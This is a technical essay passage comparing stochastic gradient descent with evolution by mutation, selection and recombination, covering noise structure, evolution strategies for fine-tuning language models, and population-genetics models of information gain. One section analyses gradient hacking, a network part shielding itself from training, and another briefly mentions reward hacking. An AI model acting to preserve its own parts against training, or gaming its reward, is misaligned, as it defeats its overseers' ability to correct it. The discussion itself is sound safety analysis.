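Critics also point to a difference in the noise. SGD computes all the slopes in a step from the same batch of examples, so their errors can be correlated. Suppose two parameters have zero slope over the full training set, but each example contributes a slope of *z* for one and 2*z* for the other, where *z* varies between examples and averages zero. In any batch, the second slope is twice the first, so SGD never raises one parameter while lowering the other. For example, if *z* averages 0.2 over a batch, the slopes are 0.2 and 0.4 and SGD lowers both parameters, while if it averages −0.3, SGD raises both.

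Symmetrical mutations have no such pattern. They are as likely to move the two parameters in opposite directions as in the same direction, and because there is no slope in either parameter, selection favours neither outcome. Whitelam calculates the noise for a search that keeps the best of *M* mutants, or the parent if none is better. In every direction at right angles to the gradient, the noise has a variance of σ²(1 − 2^−*M*) per round and is uncorrelated with the noise in the other such directions.

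Batch noise is far less even. It tends to concentrate in the directions where the loss curves most sharply, and it shrinks as the loss falls, according to *A Theoretical Analysis of Noise Geometry in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023). *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) proves for a regression model that the variance of the noise in any direction is proportional to the curvature there, up to constants. With a squared-error loss, the slope of an example's loss with respect to a parameter is the example's error times the parameter's effect on the output. A parameter with a large effect on the output therefore has both sharp curvature and slopes that vary widely between examples.

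If the same rule held for the duplicated modules, the variance of the noise across the diagonal would be about 1,000 times the variance along it. The average gradient would move the modules together while the batch noise pushed them apart, which is another reason to expect slow progress.

*A Walk with SGD* (2018) describes an older experiment on whether the shape of the noise matters. Its training runs used the gradient of the full data set plus noise of equal strength in every direction. These runs got stuck and ended with much larger parameters than SGD did, and the paper concludes that such noise hinders training and harms performance on new data. This noise resembles the noise in the mutation models, so the result counts against treating those models as interchangeable with SGD. The evidence is indirect, though, because the experiment included no mutation or selection.

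### Changing environments as batches

Defenders of the correspondence accept the example of the two parameters but deny that it separates SGD from evolution. Organisms experience a sample of possible conditions, much as a network is trained on a sample of the data. Suppose dry years favour birds with deep, long beaks and wet years favour shallow, short ones, and the two effects cancel over the long run. Fitness then has no average slope in either trait, but both traits increase after dry years and decrease after wet ones. The shared environment correlates changes in the two traits in the same way that a shared batch correlates changes in the two parameters.

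This reply shows that noise in evolution can be correlated, even though it is uncorrelated in the simplest models, but it does not show that the correlations resemble those in gradient descent. Engineers usually draw each batch at random from a fixed data set, while droughts can last for years and climates can change permanently. Batch noise also has a known relation to curvature, but the noise correlations in evolution have not yet been measured, as Vanchurin noted.

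### Whether a part can shield itself

Some AI safety researchers worry about gradient hacking, in which part of a network influences training to preserve itself even though this leaves the loss higher. *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult*, a 2023 essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, argues that no part with a differentiable connection to the loss can shield itself from gradient descent, because each update follows the slope of the loss for every parameter. Harmful changes can survive more easily in a search by mutation and selection, which accepts or rejects each mutation as a whole. A mutation that lowers the loss by 5 through one module and raises it by 2 through another is kept, including its harmful effect.

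The contrast is weaker over many rounds. A later mutation that undoes the harm also lowers the loss, so on average small mutations push the second module in the right direction too. The duplicated modules are harder to correct because a useful change to one requires a matching change to the other. Conjecture also concedes that gradient descent has slack, since a harmful part in a flat, badly conditioned region might last for an entire training run. Better preconditioners would reduce that slack. On the duplicated modules, Newton's method reaches the minimum from the starting point in one step, without a small learning rate.

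In meiotic drive, a gene gets into more than its fair share of an organism's eggs or sperm, so it can spread even if it harms the organism. *Genes did misalignment first*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares gradient hacking with meiotic drive but labels the comparison as speculation. The mechanism does not transfer easily to SGD, which adjusts one set of parameters and has no step in which parts of a network compete to be copied.

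### Whether each change must pay for itself

SGD changes every parameter in each step, while a mutation usually alters a small part of the genome. Some people conclude that training, unlike evolution, can build mechanisms whose parts are useless separately. The duplicated modules support a limited version of this claim. Raising either parameter alone by 0.1 is harmful, but a gradient step can raise both because a very small increase in either one helps.

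The advantage disappears when those slopes are zero. Suppose the loss near the starting point is 4 − *ab*, again with *a* = *b* = 0. Changing either parameter alone has no effect, so both slopes are zero and gradient descent does not move. Yet raising both to 0.1 would lower the loss to 3.99, and half of all random mutations to the pair would lower it, since the two changes only have to share a sign. Batch noise would probably move SGD off this point, and the slopes would then no longer be zero. But the gradient coordinates only changes that already have favourable slopes. This makes gradient descent stricter than selection, because under selection a useless mutation can persist by drift until another makes it useful.

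Evolution can coordinate changes too. A single mutation in a gene that regulates other genes may alter many traits and could change two duplicated structures together. Critics answer that most mutations affect few traits and that their effects are roughly additive. If so, a change that needs many matching parts is much easier for SGD, provided the gradient points towards it from the start.

Other predictions hold despite the disagreement about step size and noise. Either search can exploit a faulty score without producing anything that aims at that score, and neither favours a change for benefits that depend on later changes.

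## What a computed gradient is worth compared with trial and selection

Mutation with selection follows the gradient on average, but it may take a great many trials for that average to stand out from the noise. According to the classical theory, a network with billions of parameters needs billions of trials. Since 2025, however, several research groups have improved large language models using as few as 30 trials per step.

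### The cost of a gradient

The most direct way to measure slopes by trial is to change one parameter at a time and see how the score changes. For a network with 4 billion parameters, each step would require 4 billion runs, plus one with no parameters changed.

Computing all the slopes by backpropagation takes about as much arithmetic as running the model three times. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) estimates the number of operations for a language model with *P* parameters that processes *L* tokens, the pieces of words that such models read and write. The forward pass, which computes the output, takes about 2*PL* operations, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass takes about 4*PL*, twice as many, because each layer has to compute two sets of slopes, one for its own parameters and one for its inputs,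 which the layer before it needs.

Computing a gradient by backpropagation requires a differentiable score and enough memory to store the intermediate results of the forward pass. A trial needs neither, but it returns only the score of the changed network. That score reflects the combined effect of all the changes, so we can't tell from it which of them helped.

### Estimating the gradient from trials

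Evolution strategies (ES) combine many trials into an estimate of the gradient. In each round, the computer makes *N* copies of the network, adds random noise to the parameters of each copy and measures its reward. It then moves the original parameters toward the noise that scored well. If *ε*ᵢ is the list of random numbers for copy *i*, each with mean zero and variance 1, σ is the size of the noise and *R*ᵢ is the reward, then

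gradient estimate = (1/*N*σ) × sum of *R*ᵢ*ε*ᵢ

To see why this works, let *g* be the true gradient of the reward. For small σ, the reward of a changed copy is approximately

*R* + σ(*ε* · *g*)

where *R* is the reward of the unchanged network. Multiply this by *ε* and average over all possible noise. The first term disappears because *ε* averages zero, and the second becomes σ*g*, by the same averaging as in the derivation for one mutation at a time. Dividing by σ leaves *g*.

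With larger noise, the average is still a gradient, but of a smoothed landscape where each point's height is the average reward of the trials scattered around it. This landscape has slopes even where the reward itself jumps, for instance from 0 for a wrong answer to 1 for a right one. Policy gradients also smooth the reward by averaging, but they differentiate the probability of each output, whereas ES differentiates the probability of drawing each set of parameters.

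Consider ES applied to the ten mutants on the earlier hill. In practice, ES first subtracts the round's average reward, here a height of 17.88, which removes some of the noise. It then multiplies each mutant's height relative to that average by the mutant's changes in *x* and *y*, adds the results and divides by 10 × 0.6². This gives estimated slopes of −6.9 in *x* and −6.7 in *y*. The true slopes are both −6, so the estimated direction is almost exactly right, partly by luck. The earlier search kept only the best mutant, while ES averages all ten, which is a form of recombination. The two lowest mutants contribute more than half of each slope estimate, because a bad mutant is as informative about which way to move as a good one.

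### Accuracy in billions of dimensions

The estimate becomes far less accurate as the number of parameters, *d*, grows. If the reward is linear near the current point, each trial contributes *ε*(*ε* · *g*). The component of this along the gradient averages |*g*|, the gradient's length. The component in each of the *d* − 1 perpendicular directions averages zero, but in a single trial its size is typically about |*g*|. Averaging *N* trials reduces this error to about |*g*|/√*N* in each direction.

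There are *d* − 1 such directions, and by Pythagoras' theorem their errors combine to a length of about |*g*|√(*d*/*N*). When *d* is much larger than *N*, nearly the whole estimate is error. The cosine of its angle with the true gradient, which is 1 for a perfect estimate and 0 for one at right angles, is then

cosine ≈ |*g*| / (|*g*|√(*d*/*N*)) = √(*N*/*d*)

With 30 trials and 4 billion parameters, the cosine is about 0.00009, an angle of 89.995 degrees. Reducing the angle to 45 degrees would take about as many trials as there are parameters. Kaya and Hashemi (2026) prove in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that when the search tries each random direction both forwards and backwards, the expected squared error is (*d* + 1)/*N* times the squared length of the gradient.

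A bad angle slows the search because the errors limit the size of the step. Let *L* now be the largest curvature of the loss, *h* the learning rate and *ĝ* the estimated gradient of the loss. A step against *ĝ* lowers the loss by at least

*h*(*g* · *ĝ*) − (*L*/2)*h*²|*ĝ*|²

The first term averages *h*|*g*|², as it would with the true gradient. The second contains the squared length of the estimate, including its errors, which averages 1 + (*d* + 1)/*N* times |*g*|². The learning rate with the best guarantee and the guaranteed progress per step are both smaller than with the true gradient by this factor. For 30 trials and 4 billion parameters, the factor is about 130 million. More trials per step would reduce the number of steps, but matching one exact gradient step would still take about *d* trials in total.

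Nesterov and Spokoiny proved the classical result of this kind in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions* (2017). On convex functions, where every local minimum is also a global minimum, their random search needs at most on the order of *d* times as many steps as gradient descent, where *d* is the number of dimensions. This is a worst-case guarantee, and a particular landscape may be much easier.

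### Thirty trials for billions of parameters

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2026) tested ES on landscapes of this size. They fine-tuned all the parameters of seven language models on Countdown, a task that requires combining given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Each step used 30 trials, whereas earlier work had used populations of a thousand or more on networks with at most a few million parameters. The changed models always chose their most probable next token, so any difference in reward came from the parameters.

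The comparison was with reinforcement learning. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can change the model's behaviour. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) scores each sampled answer against other answers to the same prompt, and Dr. GRPO is a variant of it. The table gives accuracy in percent and shows the best of three GRPO results for each model.

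| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 13.0 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.7 | 14.2 | 27.8 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 10.0 | 20.1 | 37.8 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 57.0 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.9 | 13.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 | 35.3 | 42.5 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 50.2 | 61.2 |

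ES was the most accurate on every model, by 0.9 to 16.7 percentage points. Qiu and colleagues used the same ES settings for every model but tuned the reinforcement-learning methods separately for each. They also claim, based on a separate experiment with concise answers, that ES is less prone to reward hacking.

The size of the advantage depends heavily on the GRPO baseline. On the smallest Qwen model, one implementation of GRPO reached 0.5% at best and another reached 13.0%. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared Qiu and colleagues' ES code with a GRPO implementation from a different library. On Countdown with Llama-3.2-1B, they measured 15.2% for ES and 37.6% for GRPO. Their ES result is close to the 16.8% in the table, so the two teams' results differ mainly in how well GRPO performed.

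Abdi and colleagues tested two models on Countdown and three sets of mathematics problems, and GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons. Apart from that one Countdown result, the gaps were about 4 points or less. Together, the two papers show that ES can compete with GRPO on these tasks, but not that it is generally better.

GRPO is also easier for ES to beat than supervised training is because, like other policy-gradient methods, it learns about the reward only from trial results. That signal is very noisy when a long answer gets a single reward at the end. Qiu and colleagues cite a 2019 analysis by Vemula and others, in which the amount of exploration needed grows with the fourth power of the number of steps before the reward when exploring through actions, and with the square of the number of parameters when exploring through parameters. The second result would still seem to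 rule out ES for a model with billions of parameters.

### Why a poor estimate can be enough

The worst-case bound assumes the loss may curve as sharply in every direction as in the sharpest one. An error along a perfectly flat direction changes the parameters without changing the loss, so if most directions are flat, most of the error in an ES estimate doesn't affect the loss.

Suppose that only 100 of the 4 billion directions are curved, all equally, and that the gradient lies among them. With 30 trials per step, the slowdown factor falls from 130 million to about 4.4. The cosine is still 0.00009, but nearly all the error lies in flat directions. The slowdown depends on the sum of all the curvatures divided by the largest, the same ratio as in Whitelam's estimate of how many mutation rounds match one gradient step.

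In *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, Liang, Song and colleagues (2026) propose that real fine-tuning landscapes have this shape. They hypothesize that most of the improvement comes from a small number of "stiff" directions with high curvature, and that this number does not grow in proportion to model size. They cite earlier studies that fine-tuned language models within a small random subspace of the parameters, where larger models needed fewer dimensions. Other studies of trained networks found a few large curvatures and many close to zero.

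Liang and colleagues added random noise to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and tested the results on mathematics, science and common-sense questions. At every size, small populations contained changes that improved the reward. The hypothesis predicts this, but the test is indirect because they did not measure the full set of curvatures in their models. Qiu is also an author of both this paper and the one reporting the Countdown experiment.

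Their second piece of evidence is that the training reward rose quickly, peaked and then fell when they trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 mathematics problems without changing the settings. The decline with ES depended on the population size, and GRPO produced a similar but noisier pattern. Overfitting is an unlikely explanation, since the reward fell on the training problems themselves.

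A simple model reproduces the pattern with 128 directions, 16 with a curvature of 1 and the rest with a curvature of 0.05. The search soon improves the strongly curved directions, while noise builds up slowly in the others. With a small learning rate, noise in a weakly curved direction eventually lowers the reward as much as noise in a strongly curved one, but takes about 20 times as long because the parameters have to drift further before the slope pulls them back. Near-flat directions therefore delay the loss of reward from a poor gradient estimate, and only perfectly flat ones prevent it. Larger populations reduce the noise and raise the level at which the reward settles.

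### Similar accuracy from different changes

Hoy and colleagues examined how the noise changes a model. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, on 200 examples from each of four tasks: Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. ES used 30 trials per step. The table shows the percent accuracy after training on each task separately.

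| Task | Before training | GRPO | ES, 100 steps | ES, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5 | 74.5 | 75.1 | 78.6 |
| Mathematics | 61.8 | 68.8 | 72.4 | 74.0 |
| Chemistry | 63.4 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 76.5 |
| BoolQ | 83.7 | 86.6 | 87.2 | 88.1 |

ES with 300 steps was the most accurate on all four tasks, but it used about 11 times as much computation as GRPO. Even with 100 steps, it used 3.7 times as much. ES thus reached GRPO's accuracy with more computation, though far less than the worst-case bound allows.

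Hoy and colleagues also trained the model on the four tasks in sequence, with 100 ES steps for each, and measured the straight-line distance in parameter space from the original model. After the first task the distance was 87.3 for ES and 1.0 for GRPO, and after the fourth it was 173.0 and 1.84. At the four checkpoints, the ES distance was between 87 and 107 times the GRPO distance. ES spread its changes over nearly all the parameters, whereas GRPO moved about 88% of them by no more than 0.00001.

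A random walk explains the difference. In a direction that does not affect the reward, the scores are unrelated to the noise. Averaging 30 trials then gives a random number with mean zero, and the update moves each parameter by a random amount with variance α²/*N*, where α is the learning rate. These variances add up over all *d* parameters and *T* steps:

expected squared distance = α²*dT*/*N*

Hoy and colleagues used α = 0.00075, and *d* is about 4.02 billion. The formula predicts a distance of 86.8 after 100 steps and 173.7 after 400. The measured distances were 87.3 and 173.0. In longer runs, the squared distance grew 3.6% more slowly than predicted for the Qwen model and 2.4% faster for a Llama model with 3.2 billion parameters. With GRPO, the distance stopped growing after about 50 steps.

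Nearly all of the change ES makes to the parameters is therefore random drift in the biologist's sense. Hoy and colleagues mention that other researchers have found similar random walks in the evolution of the H3N2 influenza virus. The total distance the parameters move is large only because there are so many of them. After 100 steps, a typical parameter had moved by about 0.0014, slightly less than the noise in a single trial.

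The two methods changed the parameters in almost perpendicular directions, with a cosine of about 0.0001. Hoy and colleagues then mixed the final ES and GRPO models in different proportions, moving along a straight line between them in parameter space. Accuracy stayed close to the level expected from the two ends, or above it, so they found no significant loss barrier. The random walk explains this too, because the line runs mainly along directions that are flat for these tasks.

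They also moved the original model gradually along each change. Accuracy rose to its trained level within a very short distance in the GRPO direction and fell quickly beyond it, while in the ES direction it rose over a much longer distance. The similar accuracy thus comes from a small useful component in both changes, and ES adds a large displacement that is mostly irrelevant.

### Forgetting

A direction that is flat for one task may matter for another. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge that was not part of the training, accuracy fell from 77.5% to 73.8% over the four ES stages but rose to 78.3% under GRPO. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, accuracy rose from 79.7% to 81.9% under ES but fell to 78.4% under GRPO. These results do not support the claim that ES damages every other ability.

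Accuracy on the earlier training tasks also fell under ES. Averaged over three runs, Countdown accuracy dropped from 74.5% just after training on that task to 64.9% after training on the other three. With GRPO it rose from 69.2% to 70.5%. The ES runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of nearly 9 points at the end. In a single run with the Llama model, accuracy fell more under ES, from 37.4% to 20.3%, and rose slightly under GRPO.

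Abdi and colleagues found forgetting during training on a single task. They trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on Countdown and tested it on HellaSwag, a common-sense test in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. Under ES, Countdown accuracy had nearly stopped improving by about step 200, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling, to roughly 10% below its best level. Under GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy remained stable. After 500 steps, the change ES had made to the model was about 1,000 times as large as GRPO's, and again much less concentrated.

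Under the random-walk formula, the squared distance grows with every step whether or not the reward improves, so the damage can continue after learning has stopped. The formula also suggests that stopping early should limit the damage, and that running four times as many trials per step would halve the distance but take four times the computation. Abdi and colleagues acknowledge that they used a population of only 30 and measured forgetting on a single test. Hoy and colleagues' mixed results suggest that the severity depends on the model and the ability tested.

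### Larger populations

Large populations are slow to run on ordinary hardware because every trial needs its own random change to every parameter, and the computer spends much of its time generating or moving those numbers. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduced EGGROLL, which builds the change to each table of parameters from two short lists of random numbers. It fills the table by multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns needs 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. For models with billions of parameters and large populations, this made training about a hundred times faster than with plain ES.

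Each trial can now change a table only in this restricted pattern, but the average over many trials is not restricted this way. Kaya and Hashemi calculate that the shortcut increases the sampling error of the estimate by only 0.098% for a table of that size. The shortcut can also bias the average direction. They prove that there is no bias on a purely quadratic landscape, but they construct a small landscape on which the average update moves away from an optimum.

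Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to fine-tune RWKV-7, a family of language models that need little memory for each trial. With the same hardware and training time, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 35% on Countdown with EGGROLL and 23% with GRPO. EGGROLL could process 1,024 answers at once on a single graphics processor, and GRPO only 64. Part of the advantage therefore came from the choice of model, and on Qwen models the two methods performed about equally. A 14-billion-parameter model improved from 13% to 30% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from 7% to 33% on the 2025 problems.

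EGGROLL tests each random change in both directions. Kaya and Hashemi later made it more efficient by testing each change once and comparing its score with the average of the other trials. When both versions had equal training time, the new one was significantly better in nine of fourteen settings after a correction for multiple comparisons, and significantly worse in none. On grade-school mathematics problems, the gain for a model with 14 billion parameters was 7.9 points.

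Sarkar and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions on the landscape, the ES estimate approaches the true gradient in very large networks only if the noise σ shrinks faster than 1/√*d* as the network grows, because the total length of a random change is about σ√*d*. In Hoy and colleagues' experiment that length was about 95, far more than the distance of 1.84 that GRPO covered in all four tasks. With changes this long, ES averages the reward over a wide region, so it may have been following broad trends in the landscape rather than the slope at its current point.

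### Training from scratch

Nearly all of these large models had learned language through backpropagation before ES began. Even the weakest model in the Countdown experiment solved about one problem in a thousand. If no trial earns a reward, the scores are identical and ES has no basis for choosing a direction. The curvature studies that Liang and colleagues cite also examined networks near trained solutions, so they do not show that an untrained network has equally few important directions.

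ES can train smaller networks from scratch. Qiu and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Zhang and others in which ES, given a large enough population, came close to SGD's performance on a network with about three million parameters. Sarkar and colleagues trained small control networks from scratch in 16 simulated environments. EGGROLL, a faster form of ES, matched an older form in seven, did better in seven and worse in two. This comparison shows that EGGROLL keeps the strengths of ES, but it does not measure what a computed gradient would have added.

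They also used ES to train a small language model from scratch to predict text one character at a time. The model had six layers and used only whole-number arithmetic, which is difficult to combine with backpropagation. With 1,048,576 trials per step, its error on new text was 3.40 bits per byte. A model of the same depth and width, trained by SGD on batches of the same size, had an error of 3.58. But ES needed about 180 times as much processor time. The models also differed in design and number format, so the lower error may not be due to the training method.

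Population size mattered much more in this experiment than one would expect from fine-tuning. A population of two did far worse than larger ones on the same data, and Sarkar and colleagues conclude that training a language model from scratch requires large populations.

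## What populations and recombination add

ES may test many altered copies of its parameters in a step, but it ends the step with one set and discards the copies. A natural population carries differences among its members, called standing variation, into the next generation, and selection can act on them as soon as conditions change. If a drought makes deep beaks useful, a population that already includes deep-beaked birds can respond in the next generation without waiting for a new mutation.

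The mathematician John Baez states this advantage exactly in *Information geometry 16*. He shows that a population's variance in fitness equals the square of the speed at which it gains information, meaning the speed at which the proportions of its types change.

A large population also runs many trials at once. In mammals, copying errors affect about one DNA base in 100 million per generation. A particular base therefore mutates about once in 100 million generations along a single line of descent, but about once in 100 generations somewhere in a population of a million.

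### Competition between lineages

Useful mutations usually arise in different individuals. Suppose that in an asexual population of a million, mutation A raises fitness by 5% in one lineage and mutation B raises it by 4% in another. The two lineages compete, A's grows faster, and B eventually disappears. The population can have both only if B arises again in A's lineage. When A's lineage has 100,000 members, that happens about once in 1,000 generations. Biologists call this competition clonal interference, and according to *Limits to the rate of adaptive substitution in sexual populations* (2012), it can drastically slow adaptation.

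Recombination can bring mutations A and B together without waiting for a new mutation. If each is present in 10% of a sexual population, random mating soon puts both in about 1% of the offspring. The population geneticist Nick Barton uses "recombination" for both the random sorting of whole chromosomes into eggs and sperm and the exchange of segments between paired chromosomes.

Recombination also breaks up good combinations. In the earlier two-gene example, fitness was 5 with neither new variant, 3 or 4 with one, and 8 with both. If an organism with both variants mates with one that has neither, and the genes are inherited independently, half of the offspring get a single new variant and are less fit than either parent.

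### MacKay's model

The physicist David MacKay estimated the advantage in "Why have sex? Information acquisition and evolution", a chapter of his 2003 textbook on information theory. In his model a genome has *G* bits, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good bits. The population doubles each generation, and only the fitter half survives.

Without recombination, all new variation comes from mutation, which flips each bit with probability *m*. Let *f* be the share of good bits and δ = *f* − ½. A genome with more good bits than bad loses 2*m*δ*G* good bits on average, because more of the flips hit good ones. But the flips also make the offspring differ from one another, and keeping the fitter half then adds about √(*mG*) good bits. The gain per generation is

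√(*mG*) − 2*m*δ*G*

The best mutation rate is 1/(16Gδ²), which gives a gain of 1/(8δ) regardless of the genome's length, G. When nearly all the bits are good, δ is about ½ and the gain is about a quarter of a good bit per generation. MacKay counts that as about half a bit of information, since a random bit is already good half the time.

With recombination, each child takes its bits from two parents. The children are on average as fit as their parents, so the variation costs nothing. The gain is

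0.62 × √(*Gf*(1 − *f*))

where 0.62 is √(2/(π + 2)). It grows with the square root of the length of the genome. For *G* = 10⁸, the two formulas give these gains:

| Share of good bits | Good bits gained per generation, mutation only | Good bits gained per generation, recombination |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.25 | 3,055 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 2,701 |
| 90% | 0.31 | 1,871 |
| 99% | 0.26 | 621 |

With recombination, a population that starts with half its bits good reaches perfection in about 2.5√*G* generations, which is 25,000 when *G* is 100 million. With mutation alone, it needs about 100 million generations, even if the mutation rate is optimal at every stage.

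### Whether each mutation costs a death

MacKay's result contradicts an older argument that selection can add only about one bit per generation, with or without sex. Yudkowsky (2007) gives a popular version of this argument in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* and traces it to the geneticist Motoo Kimura. If two parents have 16 children and two survive, selection has halved the number of children three times, which gives 3 bits. For mammals, he estimates roughly 1 bit per generation, shared among all the genes under selection.

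Yudkowsky then argues that every harmful mutation causes one death on average. A severe mutation kills its first carrier, while a mild one spreads to many carriers before it kills one. If so, at the mammalian rate of copying errors, one bit of selection could maintain about 100 million meaningful DNA bases, or 25 megabytes.

Yudkowsky wrote a simulation to check his calculation and did not get the result he expected. Wei Dai rewrote the program and reported that the information selection could maintain grew with the inverse square of the mutation rate. If that held generally, the entire human genome of 3 billion bases could be meaningful. Yudkowsky withdrew his calculation but still believed there was a limit, because nobody observes species gaining thousands of bits per generation.

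The calculation fails because one death can remove many mutations. Suppose members of a sexual population carry an average of 10,000 mildly harmful mutations, with a standard deviation of 100. If the worse half dies, the survivors carry about 80 fewer than the average, so selection can offset roughly 80 new mutations per genome each generation. An asexual population that loses half its members can offset only about 0.7, because its best genome disappears unless at least half of that genome's offspring are exact copies.

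The saving depends on truncation selection, in which individuals survive according to their rank. Under that condition, *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) gives the same contrast as Wei Dai's program. If each gene mutates at rate μ, selection can maintain about 1/μ genes in an asexual population and up to 1/μ² in a freely recombining one.

### A message in one fly

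Part of the dispute is about what "information" means. Watkins defines it with a thought experiment in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*. Alice is in prison and can send a message to Bob only by choosing which fruit flies to breed. After many generations she releases the flies, and Bob catches one and sequences its genome. The information that selection can put into a genome is the most that Bob can learn about Alice's breeding rule from that one fly. Changes due to random drift don't count, because he can't learn anything about her choices from them.

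Watkins calculates this maximum for a model much like MacKay's, in which Alice breeds the half of the population closest to an ideal genome. With recombination, it approaches 0.11/*u*², where *u* is the mutation rate per bit, or about 115,000 bits for *u* = 0.001. At the same rate, asexual selection can keep a genome free of errors only up to about 690 bits. Longer asexual genomes can hold more, but their limit grows only in proportion to 1/*u* and the logarithm of the population size. A few hundred sexual flies would be enough to approach the limit with recombination.

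Reaching the sexual maximum requires a very long genome in which each bit matches the ideal only slightly more often than chance. Each bit then carries a little of the message, as in an error-correcting code. Watkins's formula also assumes that a child can draw every bit from a different parent. His simulations with two parents per child gave a somewhat lower capacity, but still a large advantage over asexual breeding when mutation was rare.

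### The assumption of additive fitness

Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, rejects MacKay's result and defends a limit he first derived in 1995. He measures information in observable traits. A population that changes from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to entirely blue-eyed has gained one bit. By his limit, if each pair has *N* offspring on average, the long-term gain is at most about log₂(*N*/2) bits per generation, whether or not reproduction is sexual. He concedes his derivation is not rigorous.

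Worden says MacKay's information can't be defined, because only a privileged observer could tell which bits of a genome are good. Watkins's definition largely avoids this objection, since Bob has to infer the breeding rule from the genome. No measure has become standard. In *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, Peck (2025) proposes another, based on the correlations that selection creates between organisms and their environments.

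Worden has a better case against additive fitness, which Watkins's model also assumes. A protein's shape is not a sum of contributions from separate DNA bases. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell needs all of its enzymes, so fitness is at least a product of their effects. An eye or a brain can also fail because of one wrong part.

Multiplicative fitness effects alone do not restore the one-bit limit. Ranking individuals by a product gives the same order as ranking them by the sum of the logarithms, so under truncation selection many small multiplicative effects behave like additive ones. MacKay's result is in doubt only when changes are useless or harmful without one another.

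Worden considers a new trait worth 40 bits that evolves in ten stages, each raising fitness by 2%. If one individual in 16 has the variant for a stage by chance, the variant takes about 130 generations to spread to half the population. The ten stages therefore take about 1,300 generations, a rate of 0.03 bits per generation. Worden sees no way for sex to make a variant spread faster.

But in this calculation each stage starts only after the previous one finishes. If the ten variants were useful independently, recombination would let them spread at the same time, and the trait would take about 130 generations. If each is useful only once the previous one is in place, they must spread one after another even with recombination. So the gain from recombination depends on how many independent improvements a population has available at once. MacKay's populations start with both versions of every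 bit common, which is far more variation than real genomes contain.

The biological literature supports an advantage for recombination, but a smaller and less general one than MacKay's. *Limits to the rate of adaptive substitution in sexual populations* concludes that in some organisms recombination may be the main limit on the rate of adaptation, with mutation and the strength of selection having only a weak influence. But Otto and Lenormand (2002) report that high rates of recombination often evolve only under quite restrictive conditions. Otto (2009), in *The Evolutionary Enigma of Sex*, adds that sex has several costs and that early models failed to explain why most complex organisms engage in it. The prevalence of sex would be easy to explain if every sexual species gained thousands of bits per generation.

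### Genes that do well in many combinations

Recombination also changes which genes succeed. In 2008 Adi Livnat, Christos Papadimitriou, Jonathan Dushoff and Marcus Feldman proposed that sex favours "mixability", a gene's ability to do well in many different combinations. Suppose one gene has variants A1, A2 and A3, another has B1, B2 and B3, and the nine combinations have these fitnesses:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
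|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| A2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| A3 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

All nine combinations start out equally common. In an asexual population, A1B1 has the most offspring and eventually takes over. In a sexual population that fully reshuffles its genes every generation, A1 is paired with B1 only a third of the time. A1's average fitness is therefore 1.0, against 1.03 for A2 and A3, so its share falls from 33.3% to 32.6% in one generation. B1 declines in the same way, so A1 is paired with it even less often. Both variants eventually disappear, and the population settles at a fitness of 1.1.

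The sexual population thus ends up less fit than the asexual one, although its genes work with more partner genes. Livnat and colleagues see this as a reason sex can persist without maximizing fitness. With little recombination, or if A1 and B1 had each started above 40%, the best combination would have taken over the population.

Nitish Srivastava, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues gave the mixability theory as one motivation for dropout, a method for training neural networks, when they described the method at length in 2014. Dropout switches off a random selection of units in each training step, so each unit has to be useful alongside many different sets of other units.

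### What combines improvements in training

Ordinary SGD does not recombine two parents, but each step combines improvements by adding slopes. If the slope from one example in a batch favours changing one parameter and the slope from another favours changing a different parameter, the step makes both changes. If the bits in MacKay's model are replaced with parameters between 0 and 1, the slope of fitness is 1 for every parameter. A single gradient step then improves all 100 million at once, compared with a few thousand for recombination and about one for mutation. SGD can therefore acquire improvements in parallel without sex, as long as their slopes are favourable at the same point.

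The weighted average in ES resembles Watkins's model, in which a child can draw on the whole population. Kucharavy and colleagues argue that such mixing is unnecessary and probably harmful, because useful random changes are nearly perpendicular to one another and a mixture of two is not guaranteed to be useful. On a smooth slope, though, if two small perpendicular changes each lower the loss by 1, making both lowers it by about 2. The objection has more force for large changes, where curvature matters. Kucharavy and colleagues also point out that a search that can keep its parent unchanged does not need recombination to remove harmful mutations.

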